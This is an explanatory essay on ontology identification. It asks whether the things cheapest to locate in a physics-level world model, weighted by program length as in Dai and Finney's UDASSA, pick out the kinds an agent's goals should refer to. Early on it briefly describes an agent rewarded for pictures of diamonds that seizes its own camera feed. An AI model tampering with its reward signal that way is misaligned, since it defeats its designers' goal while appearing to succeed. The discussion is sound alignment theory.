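# Are the things that are cheapest to locate in a world model the natural abstractions an agent should value?

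## How can an agent point to a thing in a world described only by physics?

Ontology identification is the problem of connecting an agent's goals to its world model when nobody knows in advance what form that model will take. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it ranks highly, and its world model is its description of its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, defines a world model as a probability distribution that links hidden states of the world to observations, together with a rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action. A utility function supplies the ranking by assigning a number to each possible course of events. People state goals in terms of everyday things, such as flowers, money or other people, but a world model written in basic physics may have no entry for any of them.

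The standard example is an agent whose designers want it to make as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, chose diamond because its amount seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Its companion article, *Diamond maximizer*, counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. Suppose the agent's world model lists only the positions of particles, or the values of quantum fields at each point. Nothing in it is labeled "carbon" or "bond". Without a rule for calculating the amount of diamond from those positions or values, the instruction "value diamonds" doesn't refer to anything definite, and no state of the model counts as better than any other.

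Defining the goal over the agent's observations does not avoid the issue, because an agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds does best by seizing its own camera feed and filling it with such pictures. To prevent this kind of self-deception, Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent learn a model of its environment and compute utility from the model. The model does not exist when the designers write the goal, so they have to write specifications (a text description, some images, a table of numbers) for the agent to match to structures in whatever model it learns. The difficulty then lies in the matching, and Hibbard accepted that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or goes on searching.

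Fixing the form of the model in advance doesn't help either. Arbital's article describes an agent that can consider only universes made of classical atoms, with carbon as a basic type of object, which makes diamond easy to count. In the real, quantum universe, this agent would see the results of quantum experiments and look for the simplest classical explanation. The article suggests this might be an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation, and we can't predict what it would do in the real one.

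De Blanc (2011) first stated the problem formally, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" to mean the set of states and entities in an agent's model. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology with a better one and its goal, which its designers defined in terms of the old one, is no longer well defined. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It learned classical physics, where temperature depends on how atoms move, and then adopts a quantum model that may not contain atoms.

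De Blanc looked for a function φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by translating it with φ and applying its old utility function U, which makes its new utility function U∘φ. When no single old state fits, φ can return a probability distribution over old states. To choose φ, he paired it with a function from old states to new ones and searched for the pair under which each model best reproduced the other's predictions about the next state and the agent's sensor readings.

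De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, wants to stand in the rightmost one, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. The best function the search found matched the ends of the new corridor to those of the old and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. He called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also had to pick the best of ten runs, and the search settled on several other solutions along the way. The corridor is also an easy test because the agent's sensors register directly when it has reached its goal, in both models. A camera can't detect diamond this directly, because glass, a photograph or a tampered cable can produce the same image.

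### More than one definition fits the past

Suppose the designers show the agent a thousand lumps of matter, each tagged as diamond or not, and accept any mapping from particle states to "diamond" that agrees with all the tags. Arbital's definition qualifies. So do a definition that leaves out carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon with the same chemistry, as long as no tag depended on it; a definition that picks out diamond until training ends and graphite afterward; and a list of the lumps tagged as diamond, with "no" for everything else in the universe. If N lumps remain untagged, there are 2^N ways to tag them, and all of them fit the evidence. More examples reduce N, but never to zero, because the lumps the agent will make do not exist yet.

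Something other than the data therefore has to break the tie, and it will also settle questions that the designers never considered. Arbital's article compares the case of carbon-14 to that of the chimpanzee. People who learned to care about persons and then find out that minds have parts must decide how much to care about a creature with only some of those parts, and they can't derive the answer from physics.

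A commenter on the same article objects that the problem is an artifact of the toy example. Hardly anyone would define diamond by hand, the commenter says, and an agent that learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same mechanism again when its physics changed. That is a good reason not to define diamond in terms of hard-coded atoms, but it does not remove the tie, because a mechanism that learns the referent of "diamond" from experience still has to favor some of the same 2^N candidates over others.

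One candidate for the tie-breaker is shortness of description. The list of tagged lumps is long. The definition that switches to graphite needs an extra clause with a date in it. "Six protons, bound to four of the same" is brief, and any exception adds to its length. (A rival approach, natural latents, asks which summaries of the world many different agents would arrive at independently.)

### Counting the bits

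Every computer program is a string of bits (0s and 1s), so it has a length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, a machine that can run any program. A very short program can output a string of a million zeros, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

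A locator is a program that takes the world model as input and outputs one thing in it, which can be a region, an object or the value of a variable. The locating cost of a thing is the length of its shortest locator. Because the locator is given the world model, it is usually much shorter than a full description of the thing. A coordinate of about 300 bits can pick out a brain-sized region of the visible universe, while a record of what that brain is doing would take up gigabytes.

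The locating-cost prior gives a locator of L bits the weight 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. That weight is the chance of producing the locator by flipping a coin for each bit of a program. Hibbard's paper uses the same formula for an agent's prior belief in a whole model of its environment, so shorter models likewise get more weight.

In a toy world made of a row of 1,048,576 (2^20) cells, each holding a number, the locator "return the cell at this address" works for every cell. The address takes 20 bits, so if the instructions take another 10, the locator is 30 bits long. If one cell holds by far the largest number, "return the cell with the largest number" finds it without an address and might take about 14 bits. That cell's weight would then be 2^16, or 65,536, times that of an ordinary cell. A gerrymandered object, such as a hundred cells chosen at random and declared to be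 a single thing, has almost no weight, because even the most compact list of the cells' addresses takes nearly 1,500 bits.

The length of the shortest program that locates a thing depends on the choice of universal computer, but for any two universal computers, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the thing. No algorithm can compute the shortest length exactly in every case, so in practice people use the shortest locating program found so far.

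### Where the formula came from

The idea of a penalty for the information needed to locate something comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who developed it in the late 1990s on a mailing list about the hypothesis that every possible universe exists. The question was how much weight each observer carries if everything exists. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is extremely short, and it eventually prints every pattern of bits, including one that encodes your mind at this moment. If only the length of the generating program matters, this counting program should be a leading explanation of your existence, which is absurd.

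Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, set out several ways to assign weights to momentary observers. He discarded one based only on the complexity of the observer's world, because worlds generated by a counting program would dominate it. Another gave an observer the weight 2^-l, where l is the length of the program that outputs an encoding of that observer. The programmer Hal Finney (1999) explained the reasoning in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, arguing that one has to count the information needed both to create a mind and to locate it in the output. A counting program needs little information to create minds, but it surrounds them with so much garbage that locating one takes an enormous number of bits.

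The proposal uses two programs. One, of length n, generates the universe. The other, the interpretation program, has length m, takes the universe as input and outputs the observer. That universe contributes 2^-(n+m) to the observer's weight. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA* (short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption"), suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with these two parts, since each part can be small compared with a program that has the whole observer written into it. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano apparently arrived at the same idea independently in 2011. When we compare two things in the same universe, n is the same for both and cancels, leaving a factor of 2^-m for each, where m is the length of the program that locates it.

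Finney also saw that the interpretation program answers an old puzzle about reading patterns into matter. In a brain-sized vat of water, billions of molecular collisions occur in each neuron-sized region in the time a neuron takes to fire. Some tiny subset of those collisions matches the firing pattern of his own neurons. But a program that selects that subset would need to contain something like a full simulation of the brain, so the vat contributes almost nothing. *Computability of consciousness* (Finney 1999) makes the same point with a couch, where finding Einstein's mind takes a much more elaborate mapping than finding it in his brain. The diamond agent faces the same problem, because a contrived enough mapping can find any amount of diamond in a puddle.

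### Belief, concern and reference

Dai and Finney's number has three possible uses, which people who argue about it do not always distinguish. As a belief, it is the probability that you are one observer rather than another. Finney wrote, "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", where measure means weight. As a degree of concern, it fixes how much each observer or thing counts in a goal. Mallah (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a post to the same mailing list, held that any reasonable goal, like social welfare, will involve a function of the measure distribution. As a rule of reference, it ranks the possible meanings of a term in a goal. If its data leave several mappings open, an agent can take "diamond" to mean the one with the shortest description, or divide its credence among them in proportion to 2^-L.

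These two uses can lead an agent to treat identical diamonds very differently. Suppose one diamond orbits the black hole at the center of a galaxy, and the other drifts in empty space at a spot that takes 40 more bits to specify. An agent that uses the number of bits needed to locate a thing to set its degree of concern will care about a trillion times more for the diamond near the black hole. An agent that uses that number only to decide what "diamond" means will count the two equally once it has settled on a definition. Many people find it incredible that a person's importance should depend on how near they are to something conspicuous, and *UDASSA* calls a version of this consequence "pretty crazy". This is a serious objection to using the number as a measure of concern, but it has little force against using it to choose between definitions.

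Whether an agent should value the things that are easiest to locate, and whether those things are the natural abstractions, are questions about reference. The other two uses matter here only because the number came from them.

### Particulars and kinds

A goal may be about one thing, such as this diamond, or a category, such as diamonds. Philosophers call the first a particular and the second a kind. Hibbard's list of structures that a specification might match includes "humans in general or specific humans", and he suggested identifying a specific person by name and address, a physical description and images. Guizzardi (2015), in *Logical, Ontological and Cognitive Aspects of Objects Types and Cross-World Identity*, describes the usual relation between the two, in which a type has objects as its instances and each object remains the same object over time while its qualities change.

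A locator for one diamond and a definition of diamond need different information. A locator for one stone in a ring has to distinguish it from every other stone in the universe, including any exact duplicate, so it generally needs a place and a time. It can draw a boundary around the right region without describing any chemistry. If the goal is to protect the stone for a century, the locator also needs a rule for tracking it over time, even if a jeweler recuts it. A definition of diamond is a program that takes any region and returns yes or no. It needs no coordinates, but it must capture what all diamonds have in common, and in a world model made of particles that means specifying nuclei and bonds.

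The agent could also get each goal wrong in a different way. If the goal is about the stone, the agent might wrongly settle on the ring, or on the stone plus a thin layer of air. If the goal is about diamond, it might settle on only carbon-12 crystals, or on anything that glitters. The designers can't specify the second goal just by pointing at the stone and adding "things like that", because the stone is a diamond, a crystal, a piece of carbon and a piece of jewelry.

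## Which things are cheap to locate?

A locator can always identify a particular thing by its place and time, so it never needs many more bits than that address takes. For example, the observable universe has a radius of about 46 billion light-years and a volume of roughly 3.6 × 10^80 cubic meters. A human brain takes up about 1.3 liters, so the universe could hold about 2.7 × 10^83 brain-sized boxes, and picking one takes about 277 bits. The universe is about 14 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^18 tenths of a second, and picking one of those takes 62 bits. Together, the place and time take about 340 bits, as much data as 43 characters of plain text.

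Hal Finney's figures were close to this. He put the location at about 300 bits and guessed that the whole interpretation program, which finds a brain and outputs its experience, could be under 1,000. In 2008 he recalled his estimate as tens of thousands of bits. The location takes too few bits to explain that gap. A program that outputs an experience also needs rules for recognizing neurons and reading their activity, and nobody has written those rules, so their length is a guess. When we compare two brains, the same rules serve for both, so their length cancels. A program that only has to return a region of space doesn't need them.

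Things can often be located in fewer bits than their addresses take. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, did this by numbering things instead of places. He argued that a theory of physics is complete only when it also specifies where the observer is, and he compared theories by the combined length of the physics and the observer's location. To locate the Sun, he imagined listing all the stars that have ever existed, about 3 × 10^22, in the order they formed. The Sun's position in that list takes 75 bits. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes another 3, and one human among seven billion takes 33.

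These numbers add up to 111 bits, which is 166 fewer than the 277 needed to specify a brain's position. Listing the stars takes fewer bits because it leaves out the empty brain-sized boxes, which are almost all the boxes in the universe. But a program that sorts the stars must first recognize a star, then a planet and a human, in a description that mentions only particles. Hutter did not count the bits for those definitions. A star might have a short one, since it is a hot, dense lump in nearly empty space. It's hard to believe anyone could define a human being in the 166 bits saved, which is about 21 characters.

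A mixed strategy avoids that definition. The program could find the Sun in the list of stars, then give coordinates within a ball around it just large enough to hold Earth's orbit. Finding the Sun takes 75 bits and the coordinates take about 123, for a total of about 198. This saves about 80 bits before counting the definition of a star, so the strategy is shorter overall only if that definition takes fewer than 80.

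### Size, duration and copies

The table gives the number of bits needed to specify the location of each of five things, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of the universe's volume divided by the thing's volume. Doubling a thing's volume halves the number of boxes of its size that fit into the universe, so its address is one bit shorter.

| Thing | Volume (cubic meters) | Bits for its place |
|---|---|---|
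| The Sun | 1.4 × 10^27 | 177 |
| Earth | 1.1 × 10^21 | 198 |
| A human brain | 1.3 × 10^-3 | 277 |
| A one-carat diamond | 5.7 × 10^-8 | 292 |
| A hydrogen atom | 6 × 10^-31 | 368 |

The hydrogen atom takes 91 more bits to locate than the brain, so its weight is 2^91 times smaller under a prior that halves a thing's weight for each extra bit needed to locate it. Larger things take fewer bits to locate only when the locator works by address. In Hutter's list of stars, a giant and a dwarf each take 75 bits.

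A thing that lasts twice as long also takes one less bit to locate, because the program can be half as precise about when to look. Hal Finney used this to answer a puzzle about whether a detailed recording of someone's brain activity would be conscious. He concluded that the recording might contribute far more to the weight of the experience than the living brain does, provided that a simple program could work out the same logical relationships from it. If the activity takes a tenth of a second and the recording survives for a century, locating the recording in time takes 35 fewer bits, which multiplies its weight by about 30 billion.

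Size and duration together imply that large, slow observers have more weight than small, fast ones. Finney tentatively accepted this, adding that people who want to upload their minds to tiny, very fast computers might lose so much weight that it would be like taking a large chance of dying. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) predicted that if anyone ever miniaturizes or greatly speeds up the human mind, we should be surprised to find ourselves with such a mind, unless there are enough of them to make up for the lost weight. If a mind is a thousand times smaller by volume and runs a thousand times faster, its address needs 10 more bits for the place and 10 for the time, so it would take about a million copies to restore the original weight.

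Having many copies makes a thing easier to locate because a program can point to any one of them. If N locators of L bits each produce the same output, their weights add up to N × 2^-L, which is the weight of a single locator of L − log2 N bits. That shorter program usually exists. Among 1,024 random addresses, about one will begin with ten zeros, and a program can leave those zeros out. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* gives the general theorem that the chance of guessing any program that outputs a given string equals the chance of guessing one of its shortest programs, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. Many locators of the same length therefore can't add much weight unless there is also a shorter one.

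Extra copies make something easier to locate only if the copies are interchangeable. If any copy of a certain book would satisfy a goal, locating one takes 20 fewer bits when there are a million copies than when there is only one. If the goal is about the copy your grandmother owned, the extra copies don't reduce the number of bits and may increase it, because a locator that looked for the only book of its kind must now distinguish her copy from 999,999 others.

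Copies also matter if the world model is a quantum one. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe splits at every quantum event, and each possible outcome happens in some branch. An address then has to specify a branch as well as a place and a time. Finney, who credited the objection to Dai, thought that specifying the branch would take so much information that such a universe would contribute essentially nothing to the weight of any observer in it. He didn't much like any of the solutions he considered. One was that apparent quantum randomness comes from a short pseudorandom program, so there is only one branch. Another was that, for some unknown reason, most branches contain the same people.

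How many more bits it takes to locate one thing than another in the same world model depends on how widely each is spread across the branches. Almost every branch that has split off since the Sun formed contains the Sun, so a locator for the Sun doesn't have to choose among them. A particular person exists only in branches where a long series of accidents happened to produce them, including, as Finney mentioned, the race among sperm cells. A thing that exists in one branch in a million, weighting branches by probability, takes 20 more bits to locate than a thing that exists in all of them. Age therefore makes things easier to locate, regardless of how long they will last.

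### Landmarks

A landmark can replace the first part of an address. Suppose a program needs D bits to find the landmark, and the target lies within a region of volume R around it. If V is the volume of the universe and v is the volume of the target, locating the target takes D + log2(R/v) bits instead of log2(V/v). This saves log2(V/R) − D bits, so the landmark helps only if it is distinctive enough to describe in fewer bits than the coordinates it replaces.

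Doubling the distance from the landmark multiplies R by eight, which adds three bits. Weight therefore falls with the cube of the distance. A stone 100 meters from a landmark gets a thousand times as much weight as an identical stone a kilometer away.

Most things people call landmarks would be hard to locate by this measure. The highest mountain on Earth is easy to describe to someone who already knows what Earth and mountains are, but a locator that starts from particles must define both concepts. Even a supermassive black hole, which is simple by the standards of astronomy, takes some description, because the program has to specify what counts as a black hole and which one to pick out. The easiest landmarks to locate are extremes of some quantity that the physics already includes, such as the point with the greatest energy density.

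### Lists and rules

A program can mark out 10 adjacent cells in a row of 1,000 by giving the position of the first one. There are 991 possible positions, so this takes about 10 bits. If the 10 cells are scattered at random, the program has to specify one of 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets, which takes about 78 bits. The scattered set therefore has about 2^68 times less weight than the adjacent one. The gap widens with size. A run of 500 adjacent cells takes about 9 bits, and 500 scattered cells take about 995, almost one bit for each cell in the row.

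A set is gerrymandered, and takes many bits to locate, only if no rule generates it and the program has to list its members. The distance between its parts doesn't matter. Cells 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000 are spread along the whole row, but "every hundredth cell" is a very short program. The ten cells that hold the largest numbers also take only a short program to locate, wherever they are. Locating five people picked at random from seven billion takes about 157 bits by Hutter's method of numbering. Locating a mother and her four children takes 33 bits for the mother, plus whatever it takes to define "child of", even if they live on five different continents.

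Parts can also belong together because they cause one another's behavior. Hal Finney imagined a woman named Alice whose brain fails for a while, but whose neurons still fire correctly because cosmic rays happen to trigger them. If one neuron stops working, a program that reads her brain probably still gives the same output, because brains tolerate errors and the program would have to tolerate them too. If thousands of neurons fire only by luck, with no signals passing between them, the program needs extra instructions to treat the cosmic rays as signals. Finney guessed that these would take at least hundreds of bits. If Alice's neurons had never been connected and had fired in the right pattern all her life by chance, no simple program could extract her experience from them. They would fire in the same places at the same times as in a healthy brain, but reading them would take as long a program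 as reading a random list.

### Following a thing through time

The saving in bits for long-lasting things assumes that they stay in place, and nothing on Earth does. The planet moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second, so a one-carat diamond leaves a box of its own size in about a fifth of a microsecond. A locator that specifies a fixed place must also specify the time to within that interval, which takes 81 bits. With such a locator, a stone that survives for a billion years takes no fewer bits to locate than one that survives for a second.

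A locator can use fewer bits if it finds the stone once and then follows it. It can start at any moment in the stone's life, as long as the program gives the right place for that moment. A billion years contains about 1.6 × 10^23 such starting points. By the same rule as for copies, they save 77 bits, so specifying the time takes about 4 bits instead of 81. Long-lasting things therefore take few bits to locate, but only because the locator contains a rule for recognizing the same thing a moment later.

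The idea of a locator that tracks its target came up in an argument about thick computers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of a person and can be split into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. He argued that either the thick computer counts as much as both thin ones together, or splitting it creates something of moral value. He found the second option worse because it is unclear when during the split the new value would appear. As Christiano read Dai's formula, the thick computer does count double, because two equally short descriptions lead to the simulation, one through each layer.

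One reply was that this treats the locator as a plain coordinate. Suppose the computer will lose one of its two layers if a coin lands heads. With plain coordinates, half of the addresses that pointed to the simulation stop working after heads, so the simulated person should expect tails with odds of two to one. But a program that has already found the computer and is following it can continue almost unchanged, so losing a layer hardly changes the program's length. Splitting the computer does lengthen the program by one bit, because both halves keep running the simulation and the program must specify which half to follow.

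Suppose an agent has a goal about one stone. If a jeweler polishes away half of the stone, its address needs one more bit, but a tracking locator needs almost the same number of bits as before. If the jeweler instead saws the stone into equal halves, the tracker also needs one more bit, to specify which half. If the goal doesn't supply that bit, it is unclear which half the agent should protect.

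Tracking also means that an object's past can reduce the number of bits needed to locate it. Suppose a cutter divides a 1,000-carat diamond into 100 pieces, one of which weighs one carat. A locator can first find the rough stone, which takes 10 fewer bits than finding a one-carat stone because it is larger, and then use 7 bits to pick out the piece. Locating this piece therefore takes about 3 fewer bits than locating an identical stone that was always small.

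### What else is cheap

Size, duration, copies and rules all tend to make everyday objects cheaper to locate than atoms and arbitrary collections. But not all cheap things are macroscopic (large enough to see and handle). There are at least three kinds of exception.

The whole universe is the easiest thing to locate, since "return the input" is about as short as a program can be. This follows from the saving for size, which keeps growing past stones and planets. The output of the counting program that Dai and Finney discussed is an extreme case. Specifying the whole output takes almost no information, but specifying a part of it takes as much as it would without the program. Hutter, who called it an "All-a-Carte" universe, pointed out that the position of our own universe's record in it contains as much information as the record itself.

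This is a problem only for an agent whose only information is the prior. Once the designers give examples of what the goal excludes, such as the ring that holds the stone, the universe as a whole no longer fits. But if they supply only pictures of the stone and ask for the easiest thing to locate that contains what the pictures show, the answer is still the whole universe.

The next exception is a point or a particle at some extreme. The electron closest to the densest spot in the universe is too small to see, but a short program can find it without any coordinates. The same is true of the first atom to form after the Big Bang, if there was a first one. Such exceptions are rare, because there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2^k things can be located in under k bits. The observable universe contains about 10^80 protons, or 2^266. Fewer than 2^200 of these can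 be located in under 200 bits, which is less than one proton in 10^19. Every one of the 3 × 10^22 stars can be located in 75 bits or less, plus the definition of a star. So a few microscopic things can be located by very short programs, but a typical one can't, whereas things that are large and few in number can all be located by fairly short ones.

Finally, types of particle take few bits to locate. A world model written in the physics of the standard model already has a symbol for each of its 17 kinds of particle, so choosing one takes at most 5 bits. "All the electrons there are" is shorter to specify than any flower, but it is of no interest to anyone. Because it is a category, a goal about one particular flower rules it out at once. It should be compared with other categories, and there its short description is much more troubling.

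### Why are you not a quark?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has criticized the use of program length to work out who you are likely to be. He asks why he is not a quark, or something else that is easier to specify in the language of physics than an observer. A program that extracts a person's experiences from a universe needs some version of the concepts "observer" and "observation". These are hard to define and seem to need a longer description than a concept that the physics already contains. A program that picks out bits at random points in space and time would almost never return a human being's stream of sensations. The large number of quarks doesn't solve the problem either, because numbering them only divides the weight of "quark" among them. Their total weight stays the same and depends on how short the definition of a quark is.

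Carlsmith calls it back-pedaling to argue that, since we are observers, "observer" must be simpler to write than it looks. If the theory led us to expect to be quarks, then finding out that we are not is evidence against the theory, and should not simply make us revise our opinion of which programs are short. He concedes that he may be asking too much, because rival theories about where you should expect to find yourself also assume that you are an observer.

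The objection is weaker when the number of bits is used only to rank possible meanings of a goal, because ranking doesn't require predicting anything. The designers' examples show people or diamonds, and no quark matches them. But "observer" still takes extra bits to specify. If the examples fit both a person and something that physics describes more simply, the simpler one gets most of the weight. Most sets of examples couldn't overcome a difference of a few hundred bits if they only made the simpler one less likely without ruling it out.

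Carlsmith's other complaint concerns what he calls "soul magnetism", as if some people attracted souls more than others. Suppose God creates a million identical men named Joe in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and you are one of them. If the shortest program that finds a Joe includes his room number in binary, you are much more likely to be in a room with a short number, whereas the natural view is that every room is equally likely. Carlsmith uses a machine that reads three symbols, each with a chance of one in three, so every additional symbol divides the probability by three. The number 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than 1, so you are 27 times more likely to be in room 1 than in room 10.

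He tests this with a bet. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, and you don't remember the other waking. The rule gives a 75% chance that you are in room 1. Someone offers you a bet that pays you $30 if you are in room 1 and loses you $70 if you are in room 2, so your expected gain is $5. But you reason this way at both wakings and accept both times, so you lose $40 each time God repeats the procedure.

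The strongest argument for soul magnetism is that infinite worlds seem to require something like it. With infinitely many Joes, equal probabilities can't add up to 1, because they sum to either zero or infinity. Some Joes must get more probability than others, and weights that shrink as addresses get longer can add up to 1. Carlsmith grants this but doesn't think it makes soul magnetism any less silly in finite worlds. He also doubts that the differences would be small for everyday numbers of people, because one extra symbol in an address already changes the odds by a factor of three.

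For an agent with a goal, soul magnetism becomes a guess about which Joe the designers had in mind. If their description fits all one million, the agent will lean toward the one in room 1. That preference is arbitrary, but the designers can easily correct it. Room 1 has an advantage of about 19 bits over the last room, since 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits and 1 has one, and a photograph of the number on the intended Joe's door eliminates that advantage.

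Carlsmith's deepest doubt is whether anyone knows what the shortest extraction programs are. He constructs a deliberately absurd case in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. The people are in rooms with prime numbers on them and wear hats of different sizes, some with singing pigeons on top. The two standard theories of observer selection give the probability of heads directly, one as 1/10 and the other as 1/2. An advocate of program length can't give a probability without knowing whether the shortest program refers to the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of.

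He makes the same point about Christiano's thick computer. Thicker wires make a computer easier to find if the program searches among arrangements of atoms, but not if it searches among computers. Similarly, a star's size is irrelevant if the program picks it from Hutter's list of stars, but if the program uses an address, each doubling in size shortens the address by one bit. Finney also worried about the choice of universal machine. Two machines agree on every length up to a constant, but within that constant they may rank two objects in opposite orders. He knew of no principle that singles out the right machine, and could only hope that one machine would someday stand out as the obvious choice.

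You could respond by treating the shortest program as uncertain. If you have no reason to think it refers to pigeons rather than hats, you can spread your probability evenly over the people and get a sensible answer. Carlsmith calls this guessing. He says that, unlike a quick estimate of the odds after a medical test, such a guess doesn't approximate any fuller calculation.

He is right about comparisons between individual things. Nobody can show that the electron nearest the densest point in the universe takes fewer bits to locate than the largest star, and a claim that depends on a gap of five or ten bits between two named objects has little to support it. Claims about large classes of things are better supported, because they don't require anyone to find the shortest program. The length of any locator that someone writes down is an upper bound on the number of bits needed. In the other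 direction, counting shows that fewer than one in 800 of the possible sets of ten cells can have a locator shorter than 68 bits, whatever machine runs the programs. A run of ten adjacent cells takes about 10 bits plus a short instruction, so a randomly scattered set almost always takes more bits on any machine that can express that instruction in a few dozen bits.

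## Does the shortest definition of a kind pick out an ordinary kind?

A kind such as "diamond" has no single location, so size, age and landmarks don't shorten the description needed to pick it out. That description is the kind's shortest definition, and its length depends on the language in which it is written.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s to show how much the choice of language matters. With 2100 as the cutoff, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before 2100. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the first implies that emeralds dug up after 2100 will be blue, and the second implies that they will be green.

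Whether "green" or "grue" has the simpler definition depends on which words you start with. Defining "grue" from "green" and "blue" takes a date and an "or". Let "bleen" be grue with the colors swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the same date and an "or" to define "green". For them, a thing is green if someone examines it before 2100 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

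The lengths of a definition in the two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, as with two universal computers. But the definitions of green and grue are probably too close in length for that limit to establish which is shorter.

Green has a shorter definition than grue when both are written in basic physics. A surface is green, roughly, if it mostly reflects light with wavelengths between 500 and 565 nanometers. Grue needs two ranges of wavelength, a date (34 bits to pick one year out of 14 billion) and a definition of "examine", which probably takes more bits than the rest. But Goodman's trick also works on the physics. Someone could replace mass and charge with two odd quantities, one equal to mass before 2100 and to charge afterward, and the other the reverse. These describe the world just as completely as mass and charge do.

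One reason to reject the odd quantities is that every law of nature that mentions them would need an extra clause with a date in it. Dorr and Hawthorne point out in *Naturalness* that such a test can rule out some vocabularies but can't single one out. An agent that looks for the shortest model of its observations would avoid the odd quantities because of those extra clauses, and the rest of the argument can take the agent's physics as given.

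### Words that refer to natural kinds

The philosopher David Lewis made shortness of definition part of a theory of meaning. He was answering Hilary Putnam, who had argued that any consistent theory comes out true of any world that contains enough things, if we may match the theory's words to things however we like. If the only constraint on what "cat" refers to is that our theories come out true, the word could refer to almost anything.

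Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that some things and classes are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to, whatever the speakers think. Eligibility falls from silver things to metal things to green things to grue things, and most classes are far less eligible than grue things. The most eligible classes are the ones physics discovers, such as things with a given mass or charge, which he called perfectly natural. Ordinary kinds inherit some naturalness from these classes through chains of definability. The chains are long for cats and pencils, and he held that they are much longer for the least eligible classes.

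This idea later became known as reference magnetism. Lewis's account doesn't always favor natural kinds, because the right interpretation also has to make most of what people say come out true. The word "grue", for example, still refers to grue things. He left it vague how to weigh naturalness against truth, and accepted that some questions would stay open. He thought that rabbit-stages (momentary slices of a rabbit's life) were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. That could matter to an agent with a goal about rabbits, since one that counts stages would want rabbits to live longer, while one that counts rabbits might just breed more of them.

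Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, had already applied the rule to what people want. Almost any behavior fits some perverse set of desires if you also attribute suitably perverse beliefs. He held that we should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. The second desire is less natural because it combines unrelated conditions.

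According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011), Lewis measured a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. This is almost the same as measuring how much information it takes to locate a kind in a world model written in physics. Dorr and Hawthorne mention an even closer variant, which counts the states of the smallest Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) that prints the definition, so a long but repetitive definition still counts as simple.

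### A person, or the air next to one

Lewis also applied naturalness to particular things. He compared his cat Bruce to a cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce. Bruce is more eligible because the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly where he ends. A program can find Bruce by starting from a point inside him and extending outward until the density drops. To find the chunk, it would have to find Bruce first and then apply an offset.

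It is harder to show that a kind has a shorter definition than its rivals. Compare "person" with "person, or the person-shaped body of air one step to the left of a person". Nobody has written a definition of a person in terms of particles, but suppose the shortest takes 100,000 bits. A program for the rival can test whether a region is a person and, if not, repeat the test one step to the right. If those extra instructions take 40 bits, the rival's shortest definition takes at most 100,040 bits.

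The 0.04% difference might not matter much on a vague balance like Lewis's. But under the locating-cost prior, only the absolute difference in bits matters, and 40 bits make "person" about a trillion times more likely than the rival.

This doesn't prove that the rival is longer, because 100,040 bits is only an upper bound. Any program for the rival becomes a program for "person" if you add a check that the region is much denser than air, so we know only that the two lengths are within a few dozen bits of each other. The shortest program for people-or-air probably finds people first, but this is a judgment about programs that nobody has written.

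There is also a rival definition for two steps to the left, one for three steps, and one for every other possible extra clause. Suppose each program uses one bit to mark whether the definition is finished or another clause follows. The plain definition then gets half of the weight, and all the longer ones share the other half. An agent that adopts the shortest definition can ignore the longer ones, but an agent that divides its credence among all of them could think it about as likely as not that the definition of "person" includes some strange extra clause, even though it gives almost no credence to any particular one.

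Definitions that leave something out are more dangerous. "Warm, dense, person-shaped thing" doesn't mention neurons, so it could be thousands of bits shorter than a definition of "person", but it also covers heated mannequins. If the designers' examples include no heated mannequins, a rule that picks the shortest definition that fits the examples will pick this one.

### When nonsense is shorter

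In *Craziness and metasemantics* (2007), John Hawthorne objected that ordinary kinds may be no shorter to define in microphysical terms than odd rivals. Lewis said that the chains of definition leading to miscellaneous classes are far longer than those leading to cats. That is true of most such classes, because there are far more of them than there are short definitions. But the objection needs only one odd class that has a short definition and fits how people use a word like "cat".

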